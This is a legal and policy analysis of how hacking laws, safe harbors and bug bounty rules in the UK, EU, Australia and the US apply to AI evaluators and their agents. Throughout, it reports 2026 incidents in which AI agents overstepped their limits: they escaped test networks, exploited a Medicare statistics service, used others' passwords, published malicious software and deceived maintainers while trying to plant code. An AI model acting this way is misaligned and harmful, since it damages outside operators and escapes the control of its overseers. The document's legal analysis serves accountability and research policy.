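The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no exception for a researcher who probes a system uninvited in order to report its flaws. Security minister Dan Jarvis promised one in December 2025, as long as researchers followed specified safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. In February 2026, the opposition proposed that ministers review the need for a defense to section 1 within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The government included the reform in its National Security Bill in May. CyberUp, which campaigns for a defense, called this "a genuine turning point" in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

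Researchers have since become less optimistic. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that the current proposal is "much narrower" than the safe harbor they had hoped for. The dispute seems to be partly about professional qualifications, since the NCSC declined to tell The Record how many of its own staff hold chartered status.

Supporters of a broad defense argue that the law obstructs work the government wants done. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, organizations covered by the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will need help from vulnerability researchers to meet their new duties, and may hire them abroad if British researchers risk prosecution. A supporter quoted by Computer Weekly says attackers already use AI to find zero-days, so defenders need legal certainty to use similar tools at scale.

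The main objection to a legal defense for security researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers, and prosecutors would have to disprove it. Operators also have a legitimate interest in deciding when strangers test their systems. AI makes both concerns more serious, since one person with an agent can probe thousands of organizations in a night. Limiting the defense to small, careful checks would partly address these concerns, but it would exclude much of what evaluators want to measure. It also probably wouldn't cover AISI's July runs, because the agents were trying to deceive maintainers rather than report a flaw to them.

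### What EU law requires

Directive 2013/40 sets minimum hacking offenses for every EU country except Denmark. Member states must punish intentional access to an information system "without right" when the person gets past a security measure. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another rights holder has authorized it and national law doesn't permit it. The directive also covers interference with systems and data, as well as tools made or supplied for these crimes.

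The directive lets countries exempt minor cases, such as those where the damage and risk are insignificant. AISI's brief entry into an isolated environment might qualify. The failed attempt to plant code is less likely to qualify, because the directive requires countries to punish attempted interference with systems and data, and the code could have spread to many users if the maintainer had accepted it.

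A recital in the directive, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret it, rules out criminal liability when a person lacks criminal intent. It gives two examples: someone who doesn't know that access is unauthorized, and someone whom a company assigns to test its own security. The second example helps a penetration tester who has the operator's agreement, but not a testing firm like Irregular when an agent enters a stranger's server, because the firm's client is the AI developer and the server's owner didn't assign anyone to test it.

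The directive leaves each country to define intent. German law recognizes conditional intent, which exists when a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it. Dutch law has a similar concept for someone who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result. An evaluator that leaves internet access on, removes a model's safeguards and knows that its agents sometimes attack outsiders would face more legal risk under these standards than under the British requirement of knowledge.

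The evaluator could argue that it trusted its precautions. In German law, a person who recognizes a risk but seriously trusts that it won't materialize is only negligent, and negligence isn't enough for a hacking offense. A written scope, a working firewall and someone watching the logs would support that defense. An evaluator that repeated a test like AISI's without changing it would struggle to show such trust.

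### Countries that protect uninvited researchers

CyberUp argued in April 2026 that Britain had fallen behind other countries in protecting researchers, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026). Belgium and Portugal now protect them by statute, the Netherlands protects them through guidance to prosecutors, and Germany has a draft law.

| Country | Source of protection | Purpose and payment | Limits on the test | Reporting | Data |
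|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Statute since 2023, now part of its 2024 cybersecurity law | No fraudulent or harmful intent; official guidance rules out demanding payment | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | First notice to the operator and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, full report within 72 | No publication without the center's consent; guidance calls for deleting data |
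| Portugal | Amendment to its cybercrime law, published December 2025 | Sole aim of finding flaws and improving security; no gain beyond normal professional pay | No disruption or altered data; no phishing, password theft or malware | Immediate report to the operator and the national cybersecurity center | Confidential; deletion within 10 days of the fix |
| Netherlands | Prosecution guidance of 2020 | A substantial public interest | Proportionate, with no less intrusive way to show the flaw | Prompt report to the operator | Copy no more than needed |
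| Germany | Justice ministry draft of 2024 | Intent to find a flaw and report it; no payment rule | Only access needed to find the flaw | To the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office; no fixed deadline | No deletion deadline |

Statutes give researchers more certainty than guidance does. A Belgian researcher who meets the statute's conditions commits no hacking offense, whereas a Dutch prosecutor applies guidance after the fact to decide whether the research was justified. Dutch courts make a similar judgment. In 2013, a court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 after he used someone else's login to expose weak security at a medical laboratory. The court accepted that he acted in the public interest but found that he had opened and printed more patient files than he needed.

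A German case shows why researchers want hacking laws changed. In 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software. The password opened a database of other customers' information, and he reported the problem. A government draft law would have protected access that was necessary to find a flaw, but prosecutors could still have argued that he had found the flaw when he found the password and didn't need to use it. The government that wrote the draft collapsed in November 2024, and the coalition that took office the following year also promised legal certainty for security researchers.

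### Could an autonomous agent meet the conditions?

None of these protections fits the unplanned contacts of 2026. The evaluators were trying to measure their models and the agents were trying to complete their tasks, so nobody entered the outside systems to get a flaw fixed. Reporting the flaw afterwards doesn't meet the purpose requirement in the Portuguese statute or the German draft.

An evaluator that deliberately sends an agent to look for flaws in Belgian or Portuguese systems has a better chance of legal protection. The purpose requirement in these statutes applies to people, and an evaluator can meet it even if its agent has no legally recognized purpose. The evaluator must also keep the agent within the statutes' limits. Several of the agents from 2026 would have broken Portugal's rules on technique, since they published malicious software, deceived people and used other people's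 passwords. An evaluator could block some of these actions with technical controls, but it's difficult to write a control that recognizes when an agent has done just enough to confirm a flaw.

The ban on seeking payment is easier to meet. Portugal allows normal professional pay, which should include the ordinary fee a developer pays a testing firm. The firm would have to make sure its agent didn't request a reward from the operator, as a model trained on bug reports might.

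Belgium's 24-hour deadline starts when the researcher discovers the vulnerability, but the statute doesn't specify whether a flaw counts as discovered when an agent records it in its log or when a person learns of it. Those events may be weeks apart. Anthropic, for example, found its April break-in only in July. An evaluator would be safer treating the log entry as the discovery and setting up an alert that reaches someone the same day.

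Portugal's 10-day deadline for deleting data could conflict with evaluators' need to keep evidence, because an agent's logs contain whatever it read and are also the best evidence for any lawsuit or investigation. Evaluators could delete the copied data and keep the agent's commands, but they would need a reliable way to find every copy, including any held by the company that hosts the model.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

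Australia's Criminal Code has no comparable defense for uninvited researchers. Under section 478.1, a person commits an offense by intentionally causing access to restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. Restricted data is data behind an access control system. The maximum sentence is two years. A person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so it is fairly easy to attribute an agent's access to its evaluator.

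In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending failed to get data from an Australian Medicare statistics service by the normal route and exploited a flaw to reach internal files. Those files were probably restricted data. It is less clear whether other Australian cases involved restricted data. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that one model used crafted queries to infer details about the structure of a fire-history database in New South Wales. A court would have to decide whether the service's controls restricted access to those details.

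OpenAI says it didn't intend the activity, and intent is again the main obstacle to a prosecution. But Australian law also lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance with the law. Evidence that managers ignored repeated warnings about AI agents would be relevant. An employee, officer or agent of the company must still carry out the physical part of the offense. "Agent" here means a legal representative, so prosecutors would have to rely on the conduct of the staff who launched the model.

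In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The mandate of Parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI also covers the adequacy of existing laws, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*. At an October hearing, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

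The Australian Federal Police gave the parliamentary inquiry its clearest answer on criminal liability when the independent MP Kate Chaney questioned them. They had received no formal report of a crime, hadn't opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but the police answer doesn't support that, because the police had not investigated. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

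The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate government review. One is for agencies to consider a "failure to prevent" offense for a company that develops an AI model that causes harm, if the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offense would focus on the company's precautions rather than its intentions. As described, it covers the model's developer, so it might not apply to an outside evaluator that left a network open. The government expects to announce details of its wider AI standards by the end of 2026 and bring them to Parliament in 2027.

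### One test under three countries' laws

Suppose an evaluator in London tests an AI agent whose model is hosted in the United States. A machine in London sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns a command, and the machine runs it. The agent leaves the test network and uses a password it found online to enter a company's server in Germany.

British law applies even though the server is abroad, because the evaluator was in Britain when it launched the agent. The Computer Misuse Act requires a "significant link" with the country, and for section 1 either the accused's location or the target computer's location is enough.

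German law applies because the server is in Germany. The directive requires member states to claim jurisdiction over attacks on systems in their territory, even when the attacker is elsewhere. German prosecutors could also use the broader standard of conditional intent. They would have to charge individuals, since Germany doesn't hold companies criminally liable. Authorities can still fine a company in some cases.

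The American claim is the weakest of the three. The CFAA can protect a computer outside the United States if its use affects American commerce or communications, which may be true of the German server. But only the model is in the United States. In the *Perplexity* case, the Ninth Circuit asked which machine communicated with Amazon, and here the London machine communicated with the server. If the evaluator had run the agent's tools on an American cloud service, the connection would have started in the United States and the claim would be stronger.

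If the German company had consented to the test, the access would have been authorized under all three laws, since each depends on whether someone entitled to control the system agreed. A British warrant can prevent liability under British law, but German law doesn't recognize it as the company's consent. The US Justice Department's policy on security research guides only federal prosecutors. Belgium's statute wouldn't protect a researcher in Brussels who entered the same German server.

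AISI's staff might claim immunity in Germany as foreign officials performing official duties, but that protection is uncertain when a state hasn't agreed to the activity on its territory. In 2020, Germany obtained an arrest warrant for Dmitry Badin, a Russian military intelligence officer accused of hacking its parliament. His case involved deliberate espionage, unlike an AISI test gone wrong, but it shows that working for a foreign government doesn't automatically prevent German charges.

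Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia all belong to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Their laws are similar because the treaty requires members to criminalize intentional access to computer systems without right. It also excludes authorized testing from its offense of making or supplying hacking tools. China isn't a member, but its Criminal Law prohibits intrusion into computer systems used for state affairs, defense and advanced science, and punishes taking data from other systems when the circumstances are serious.

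When several members claim jurisdiction over the same case, the convention requires them to consult, where appropriate, about which should prosecute. It doesn't rank their claims or require one country to honor immunity granted by another. The courts in a suspect's own country may have to decide where the suspect can be tried. The United States sought the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government systems, and in 2018 the High Court in London refused, partly because he could be tried in Britain.

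## What do safe harbors protect, and where do they stop?

The United States has no federal statute like Belgium's that excuses uninvited security researchers from its hacking law. American testers rely on safe harbors, which are promises not to pursue people who test in good faith under stated conditions. A safe harbor protects a tester only from whoever it binds, so a company can still sue despite a prosecutor's policy, and a company's promise doesn't stop prosecutors or other companies from taking action.

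| Protection | Whom it binds | What it covers | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, as internal guidance | Charges under the CFAA | State prosecutors, regulators and anyone with a civil claim |
| Copyright exemption | Copyright owners, prosecutors and courts, as law | Bypassing technical locks on software | Anyone relying on a different law |
| System owner's promise | The company that makes it | That company's claims over its own systems | Prosecutors, customers, suppliers and other outsiders |

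### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy was still in force in May 2026, with its wording unchanged.

The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors takes its definition of good-faith security research from the head of the US Copyright Office. The researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that type of device or online service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

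Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do good-faith research and did so. This is the last of eight factors they consider, which also include the sensitivity of the system, the likely harm and the need for deterrence. They must also consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, which makes it less likely that a local office will misread the policy.

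The same chapter helps testers who break the terms of their permission. The department won't argue that a contract automatically withdrew someone's authorization when a condition was met. So if an agent keeps using a working login after the agreed test window closes, federal prosecutors would probably treat this as a contract dispute. That changes if the operator sends the evaluator a clear written demand to stop and the agent continues.

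Defendants can't enforce the Justice Department's charging policy in court, and it has no effect on state prosecutors, who enforce their own hacking laws, such as California's section 502. Under the policy, federal prosecutors are supposed to consider whether another jurisdiction would prosecute effectively if they declined. The department also can't waive the right to sue that Congress gave victims in the CFAA.

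### Copyright law and locked software

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An evaluator could violate this law without touching anyone else's computer, for example by having an agent decrypt the software inside a router the evaluator bought. Copyright owners can sue, and bypassing these measures willfully and for commercial gain is a crime.

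Congress included a permanent exemption for security testing, but it requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office, and one has covered security research since 2015. It lets researchers bypass locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, or on other computers with the owner's or operator's authorization. The bypass must be solely for good-faith security research, which the exemption defines in almost the same words as the Justice Department. The exemption doesn't protect anyone from other laws, including the CFAA, and doesn't allow researchers to distribute their lock-breaking tools.

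In 2024, AI researchers asked for another exemption so they could study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased and sexually explicit outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the council (an industry coalition) and a group of academics supported an exemption that wasn't limited to security or safety.

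Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. She agreed that the subject was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, which section 1201 doesn't govern. A copyright exemption wouldn't make a company reopen an account it had closed under its terms of service. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

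The researchers didn't get the exemption they wanted, but the ruling still helped them a little. If section 1201 isn't what stands in their way, much of their ordinary work, such as typing awkward questions into a chatbot, probably doesn't violate it. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for outsiders to report flaws, had campaigned for the exemption. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* concluded that the ruling had reduced researchers' legal risk without giving them the full protection they had asked for.

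In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office says it plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. If the Librarian agrees, the security-research exemption will last until October 2030. The office is also taking comments on proposals for new or broader exemptions, with deadlines from December 7, 2026, to March 22, 2027.

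### Anthropic's disclosure policy, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, sets out how outsiders may test the company's systems and report flaws. Its structure is fairly typical, but its promises are cautious.

GitHub says it considers research that follows its policy to be "authorized" conduct under the CFAA and section 1201, which gives researchers a defense against a prosecutor as well as against GitHub. Anthropic encourages researchers to look for flaws but never calls their research authorized. A researcher who followed Anthropic's rules would have to argue that the company's invitation amounted to consent, but would have a good case.

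The policy also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This condition is circular because whether they comply with the hacking laws depends on whether Anthropic has authorized them.

**Waiver of claims.** Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy. It decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith, but will generally presume they did if they follow its guidelines. A court would probably require Anthropic to use that discretion honestly. Still, in a dispute, Anthropic would be both the potential plaintiff and the one deciding whether the researcher deserved protection. Anthropic repeated this clause in the May 2026 policy for its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

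Anthropic's policy covers internet-facing systems that the company owns, operates or controls. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists, and they may not download data, deceive staff or attack other people's accounts. Adversarial testing of Anthropic's models is out of scope, so the policy's written promise does not cover someone who probes Claude for dangerous hacking abilities. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but asks researchers to send them to a separate address.

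**Third parties.** The policy excludes systems that a third party, including any of Anthropic's service providers, owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain". For example, if Anthropic hired a company to run its help desk and the servers behind it, the policy wouldn't cover the help desk, even at a web address ending in anthropic.com. A researcher who saw only the address might think it did.

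The researcher would need the supplier's permission, either directly or through a contract that let Anthropic grant it. Deleting the exclusion wouldn't provide that permission, because Anthropic, like the hospital with its billing supplier's portal, is only a customer and can't consent on the supplier's behalf. Anthropic also can't waive the supplier's claims, so the supplier could still sue even if Anthropic promised not to.

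### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne tried to fill some of these gaps in January 2026 with standard terms that companies can adopt for research on their AI systems. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's biased answers may not be evidence of one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* makes the same point about most companies' disclosure policies.

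According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt the terms agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party takes legal action against them over authorized work. The terms apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so they don't give researchers permission to enter a third party's computers.

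HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance is stricter on companies than Anthropic's policy is. Under the guidance, a company shouldn't decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. However, adopting the safe harbor doesn't add systems to a company's program. If the program covers the company's website but not its models, the models stay excluded until the company changes the scope.

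Adoption is hard to measure. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their program pages. HackerOne's announcement named customers, including Anthropic and General Motors, but didn't say which had adopted the AI terms. The field for the AI terms is blank in Anthropic's program data from May 2026, which doesn't show whether Anthropic has adopted them.

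### Protecting evaluators from the companies they study

The campaign for AI safe harbors began with researchers who feared reprisals from the companies whose models they were testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to commit voluntarily to not suing good-faith researchers and to protecting them from account suspension. The second commitment matters more in everyday work, because a developer is unlikely to sue a graduate student for making its model write an exploit, but an automated system may close the student's account the same day and end the project.

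Longpre said in a talk on the proposal that researchers without connections to the leading labs worried about losing access, and sometimes about their chances of being hired there. Developers choose which outsiders get permission. OpenAI, for example, vets the members of its testing network and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop. A researcher whose findings might embarrass a company may not want to depend on its invitation.

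Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is difficult because a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that developers could explain suspensions and hear appeals. Vetting would work better for cyber tests, because a company can't safely leave a suspicious account open while it considers an appeal. It would still favor people at established institutions, though less than companies' own selection of researchers does.

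Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) brought the safe harbor proposal to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that the implicit threat of bans discourages independent safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) also called for safe harbors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) extends the idea to auditors, who would use non-public information to check developers' safety claims. It calls for policymakers as well as developers to create "targeted" safe harbors, available only to auditors who follow established best practices. Several of its authors have an interest in the outcome because they work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, but the proposal places more demands on evaluators than the 2024 version did.

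### Would careless developers benefit?

The main objection to a safe harbor for AI testing is that it could excuse the companies that most need to be careful. If Congress protected everyone who tested AI models in good faith, OpenAI could claim protection for the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face would then have to pay for its own investigation and repairs, and OpenAI would have less reason to secure its next test. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger, since they want safe harbors that avoid "a liability gap".

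Supporters can reply that protection would depend on conditions, and that a court could decide afterwards whether the evaluator had met them. It could ask whether the evaluator checked its network before the run, whether anyone watched the logs, and how soon the evaluator stopped the agents. OpenAI would struggle to meet such conditions for its July tests because it restarted them after repeated warnings and without its reasoning monitor. Anthropic and Irregular would also struggle because neither confirmed that the network was closed.

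This reply is persuasive about the worst cases, but it weakens the safe harbor for everyone else. Researchers want to know before a test whether the law will protect them. A large developer can afford several years of litigation over whether its precautions were good enough, and an independent researcher usually can't. Specific conditions would help, such as a required connection test and a minimum period for keeping logs, because evaluators could check in advance whether they meet them.

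The objection also applies much more to some safe harbors than to others. A developer's promise not to sue or suspend a researcher doesn't limit the legal claims of an outside company that the researcher's agent harms. A statute could limit those claims, depending on how Congress wrote it. Congress could protect careful evaluators from prosecution and from developers' claims while leaving victims free to seek compensation. That would answer most of the objection, though small evaluators would need insurance.

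### The break-ins of 2026

None of the existing safe harbors fits the break-ins of 2026 well. The evaluators were measuring models, which makes it hard to satisfy the word "solely" in the Justice Department's definition or the purpose requirements in the Portuguese statute and the German draft. Evaluators have a better argument under the Justice Department policy's separate requirement that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorized.

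The copyright exemption might have helped OpenAI at an earlier stage. If an agent had bypassed a technical lock in OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, OpenAI could have argued that it was doing security research on its own machine, though it would have faced the same question about its purpose. The exemption could not apply once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI didn't own those servers or have Hugging Face's authorization.

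AISI's case comes closest to being covered by an owner's safe harbor, because its agents misused GitHub, which promises not to act against "accidental or good faith violations" of its research policy. AISI didn't intend what happened, but the promise is for people looking for flaws in GitHub's own products, and AISI's agents were attacking someone else's project. GitHub also couldn't have waived the maintainers' legal claims.

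HackerOne's terms would have protected an evaluator only if the agent had entered the AI system of a company that had adopted them and stayed within that company's program. Longpre's proposal might have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from suspending AISI's accounts after the July runs, but it wouldn't have bound anyone whose systems the agents reached.

A victim can still decide afterwards not to sue, as Hugging Face indicated it had. That decision did not bind California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over the same attack.

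## What rules do bug bounty programs set for AI agents and machine-written reports?

The main bug bounty platforms let people use AI agents to look for flaws, as long as a person checks each finding before submitting it. HackerOne and Bugcrowd tightened their rules in 2026 after AI tools multiplied the number of reports. Bug bounty programs give permission to find and report flaws, so an evaluator that wants to measure a model on the same systems will often need a separate agreement.

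### How a bounty program gives permission

In a bug bounty program, a company offers to pay outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Its policy lists the systems they may test, the methods they may not use, and the rewards. A finder reports a flaw with steps to reproduce it, and the company usually pays the first person to report a flaw it can confirm. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, whose staff triage the reports, separating real flaws from mistakes. A vulnerability disclosure program is similar but doesn't pay.

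A public bounty policy can serve as a standing authorization. It usually covers anyone who follows its rules, whereas the hospital's letter named one tester and a set of dates. As with other safe harbors, how well it protects a tester in court depends on its wording. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* put any system missing from a program's target list out of scope. Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct* warns that people who test out-of-scope systems without explicit permission may face legal complaints.

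Permission to test doesn't depend on the reward. CodeAI, which runs the Code.org website, paused its paid program in 2026 but still allowed good-faith tests of the listed targets. A company can't give permission to test other people's systems. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of harmful behavior by its agents, but testers who connect those agents to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections, must follow the terms of any third party involved.

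Many companies offer no standing permission to test their systems. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws. Others published little more than a contact address, which lets people report flaws but doesn't give them permission to look for any.

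### The rules compared

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* has the most detailed rules on AI agents, which HackerOne calls hackbots. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* covers reports written with AI, and Bugcrowd announced new penalties on March 10, 2026. Individual companies add their own rules, including Anthropic in its bounty policy and GitHub in its *Rules of Engagement* and a 2026 blog post, *Raising the bar*. A dash in the table marks a point that the quoted rules don't address.

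| Program and version | Autonomous agents | Request limits | Human review | Disclosure of AI use | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, as of November 2026 | "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner" | Each program's limits; no "excessive traffic" | Human experts must "investigate, validate, and confirm" flaws | — | For bulk submission: final warning, 12-month ban, permanent ban |
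| Bugcrowd, code of November 2025, terms as of June 2026, penalties of March 2026 | — | "immediately suspend" automated tools if the target slows down | "manually review and validate" reports | — | Review after 10 in a row, with a possible 30-day suspension; permanent ban for submission farming |
| Intigriti, as of March 2026 | — | Programs may ban automated tests or limit their rate | "Personally identify and verify" the flaw | "Disclose when and how AI was used" | Closure without a reply, slower review, possible removal |
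| Anthropic, May 7, 2026 | — | No tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic" | "You must validate all vulnerabilities" | — | Closed as "Not Applicable" |
| GitHub, rules as of May 2026 | AI tools welcome | No large-scale scanners or tools with excessive output | Finder must validate AI output | — | Possible loss of reputation on the platform |

HackerOne's ban on full autonomy is most naturally read as letting an agent test on its own if a person checks its findings. The sentence after the ban requires human experts to confirm flaws before submission, and another passage accepts that members will use "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents". A program's staff could read the rule as requiring supervision of the testing too, so an evaluator should ask them. When HackerOne co-founder Prins announced the rule in *Welcome, Hackbots*, he wrote that hackbots must not be fully autonomous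 "yet", but the current code omits that word.

A company on HackerOne can also ban all automated testing. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne urged companies to reconsider such bans and judge reports by their quality, but an evaluator has to follow any ban still in place.

Intigriti's wording is harder for an agent's user to satisfy, because findings must be issues the user has "directly discovered, tested, and understood". A user can reproduce and come to understand a flaw that an agent found unattended, but can hardly claim to have discovered it directly. Some open-source projects also require reporters to disclose AI use. Willison quotes a rule from the security team of Django, a framework for building websites, which since July 2025 has told reporters to name the AI tools they used and explain what they used them for.

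HackerOne's standard penalties are harsher for bad reports than for unsafe testing. Someone who submits false reports in bulk gets a final warning for the first offense and a 12-month ban for the second, while someone whose testing degrades a customer's service first gets an educational message and is banned only at the fifth offense. This difference fits a platform whose main problem in 2026 was the volume of reports, though HackerOne can depart from the standard penalties.

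A penalty can also remove a tester's authorization. Intigriti tells members that they have no permission to hack the systems in its programs while their accounts are restricted. If an evaluator loses its account over bad reports and leaves its agent running, the agent's next test may be unauthorized access.

### What the flood of reports did

curl, an open-source program for transferring data that a vast range of other software uses, shows how quickly AI-assisted reports changed. In May 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who submitted what he called AI slop. He said the project hadn't yet seen one valid security report made with AI help, according to Willison. By the time curl announced it was ending its bounty, in January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes,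 according to a Swedish news report quoted in mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month and moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell sharply. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Because the project had ended rewards and changed platforms at the same time, he couldn't tell how much each change had reduced the number of reports.

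Report volume then rose again without any payments. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. It also reported that about 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and that slop was no longer a problem. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison quotes. At one a day, a 15% confirmation rate would mean roughly one real vulnerability a week and six other reports that the team still has to read. Stenberg described the pressure as unprecedented and wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

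Ending the bounty therefore didn't solve curl's workload problem, though it may have discouraged people who only wanted money. The later reports were harder to deal with because many were correct, and a maintainer can't dismiss a detailed, plausible report after a quick look.

The platforms saw similar growth. Bugcrowd said in March that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of HackerOne's surge to February, when more advanced models came out. HackerOne's volume in the third quarter was 130% higher than a year earlier. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before submitting to a paid program, but unpaid disclosure programs remain open to everyone. Its AI agents process nearly half of all reports and automatically close clear spam and duplicates. A person reviews the decision if the researcher comments on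 it.

GitHub replaced cash with merchandise for reports of low security impact, according to CSO Online's *GitHub scales back bug bounties, reminds users security is their responsibility too* (2026). An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) lists Bugcrowd, curl and Nextcloud among the organizations overwhelmed by AI-generated fake reports. It says some organizations suspended their programs but does not specify which.

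Good evidence also shows that agents find real flaws. XBOW, a company that builds an AI hacking agent, told HackerOne that it had reached 11th place in the platform's US ranking after submitting 65 reports, 20 of them on critical findings. It reached first place in mid-2025. The count doesn't show how many reports the companies accepted, and a ranking reflects volume as well as skill. curl's confirmation rate is stronger evidence because it comes from the people who had to check the claims.

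Intigriti's *Common misconceptions debugged* reports that the share of valid submissions has stayed constant on its platform, so slop isn't rising as a proportion. This is compatible with maintainers' complaints, because if reports double and the valid share stays the same, the number of bad reports also doubles.

### Who answers for the agent?

The account holder is responsible for what an AI agent does on the account, under the rules of all three platforms. Bugcrowd's terms make members responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, and HackerOne (2026) has a similar rule. If an agent with a saved login submits a report by itself, the account holder has broken the rule on human review, whatever instructions the agent had.

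Companies have extra duties under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect on May 11. If an AI developer hires a testing firm to run the developer's model against bounty targets, the firm must use a commercial account, name an owner who verifies their identity every year, and take responsibility for everyone who uses the account. It must also tell HackerOne that it is acting for a client. The developer has no duties to HackerOne or its customers under these terms unless it has its own account, though someone the model harms could still sue the developer.

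A firm may find Bugcrowd harder to use. After ten invalid reports, Bugcrowd requires proof that an individual hacker owns and operates the account, which an evaluator whose staff share one automated system couldn't truthfully provide.

An evaluator's contract with the target company is less clear when its agent finds nothing. HackerOne's members accept a program's policy by submitting a report, so an evaluator that never submits one may never have agreed to the policy. The rules still apply, because the policy is also the evaluator's only permission to test.

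### Measuring a model on bounty targets

Bounty targets appeal to evaluators because they are real systems with real defenses. HackerOne has encouraged their use for evaluation. Prins wrote that people who run hackbots could demonstrate their abilities "in a real-world benchmark setting". An evaluator could also argue that a company loses nothing when a tester counts its successes, as long as the tester reports every flaw and stays within the program's limits.

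That argument works for an ordinary bug hunt whose results someone tallies afterwards, but many program policies restrict the tester's purpose. Anthropic presumes good faith only if testers examine its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. An evaluator that also wants to score a model doesn't meet that condition, so its safe harbor would depend on Anthropic's discretion.

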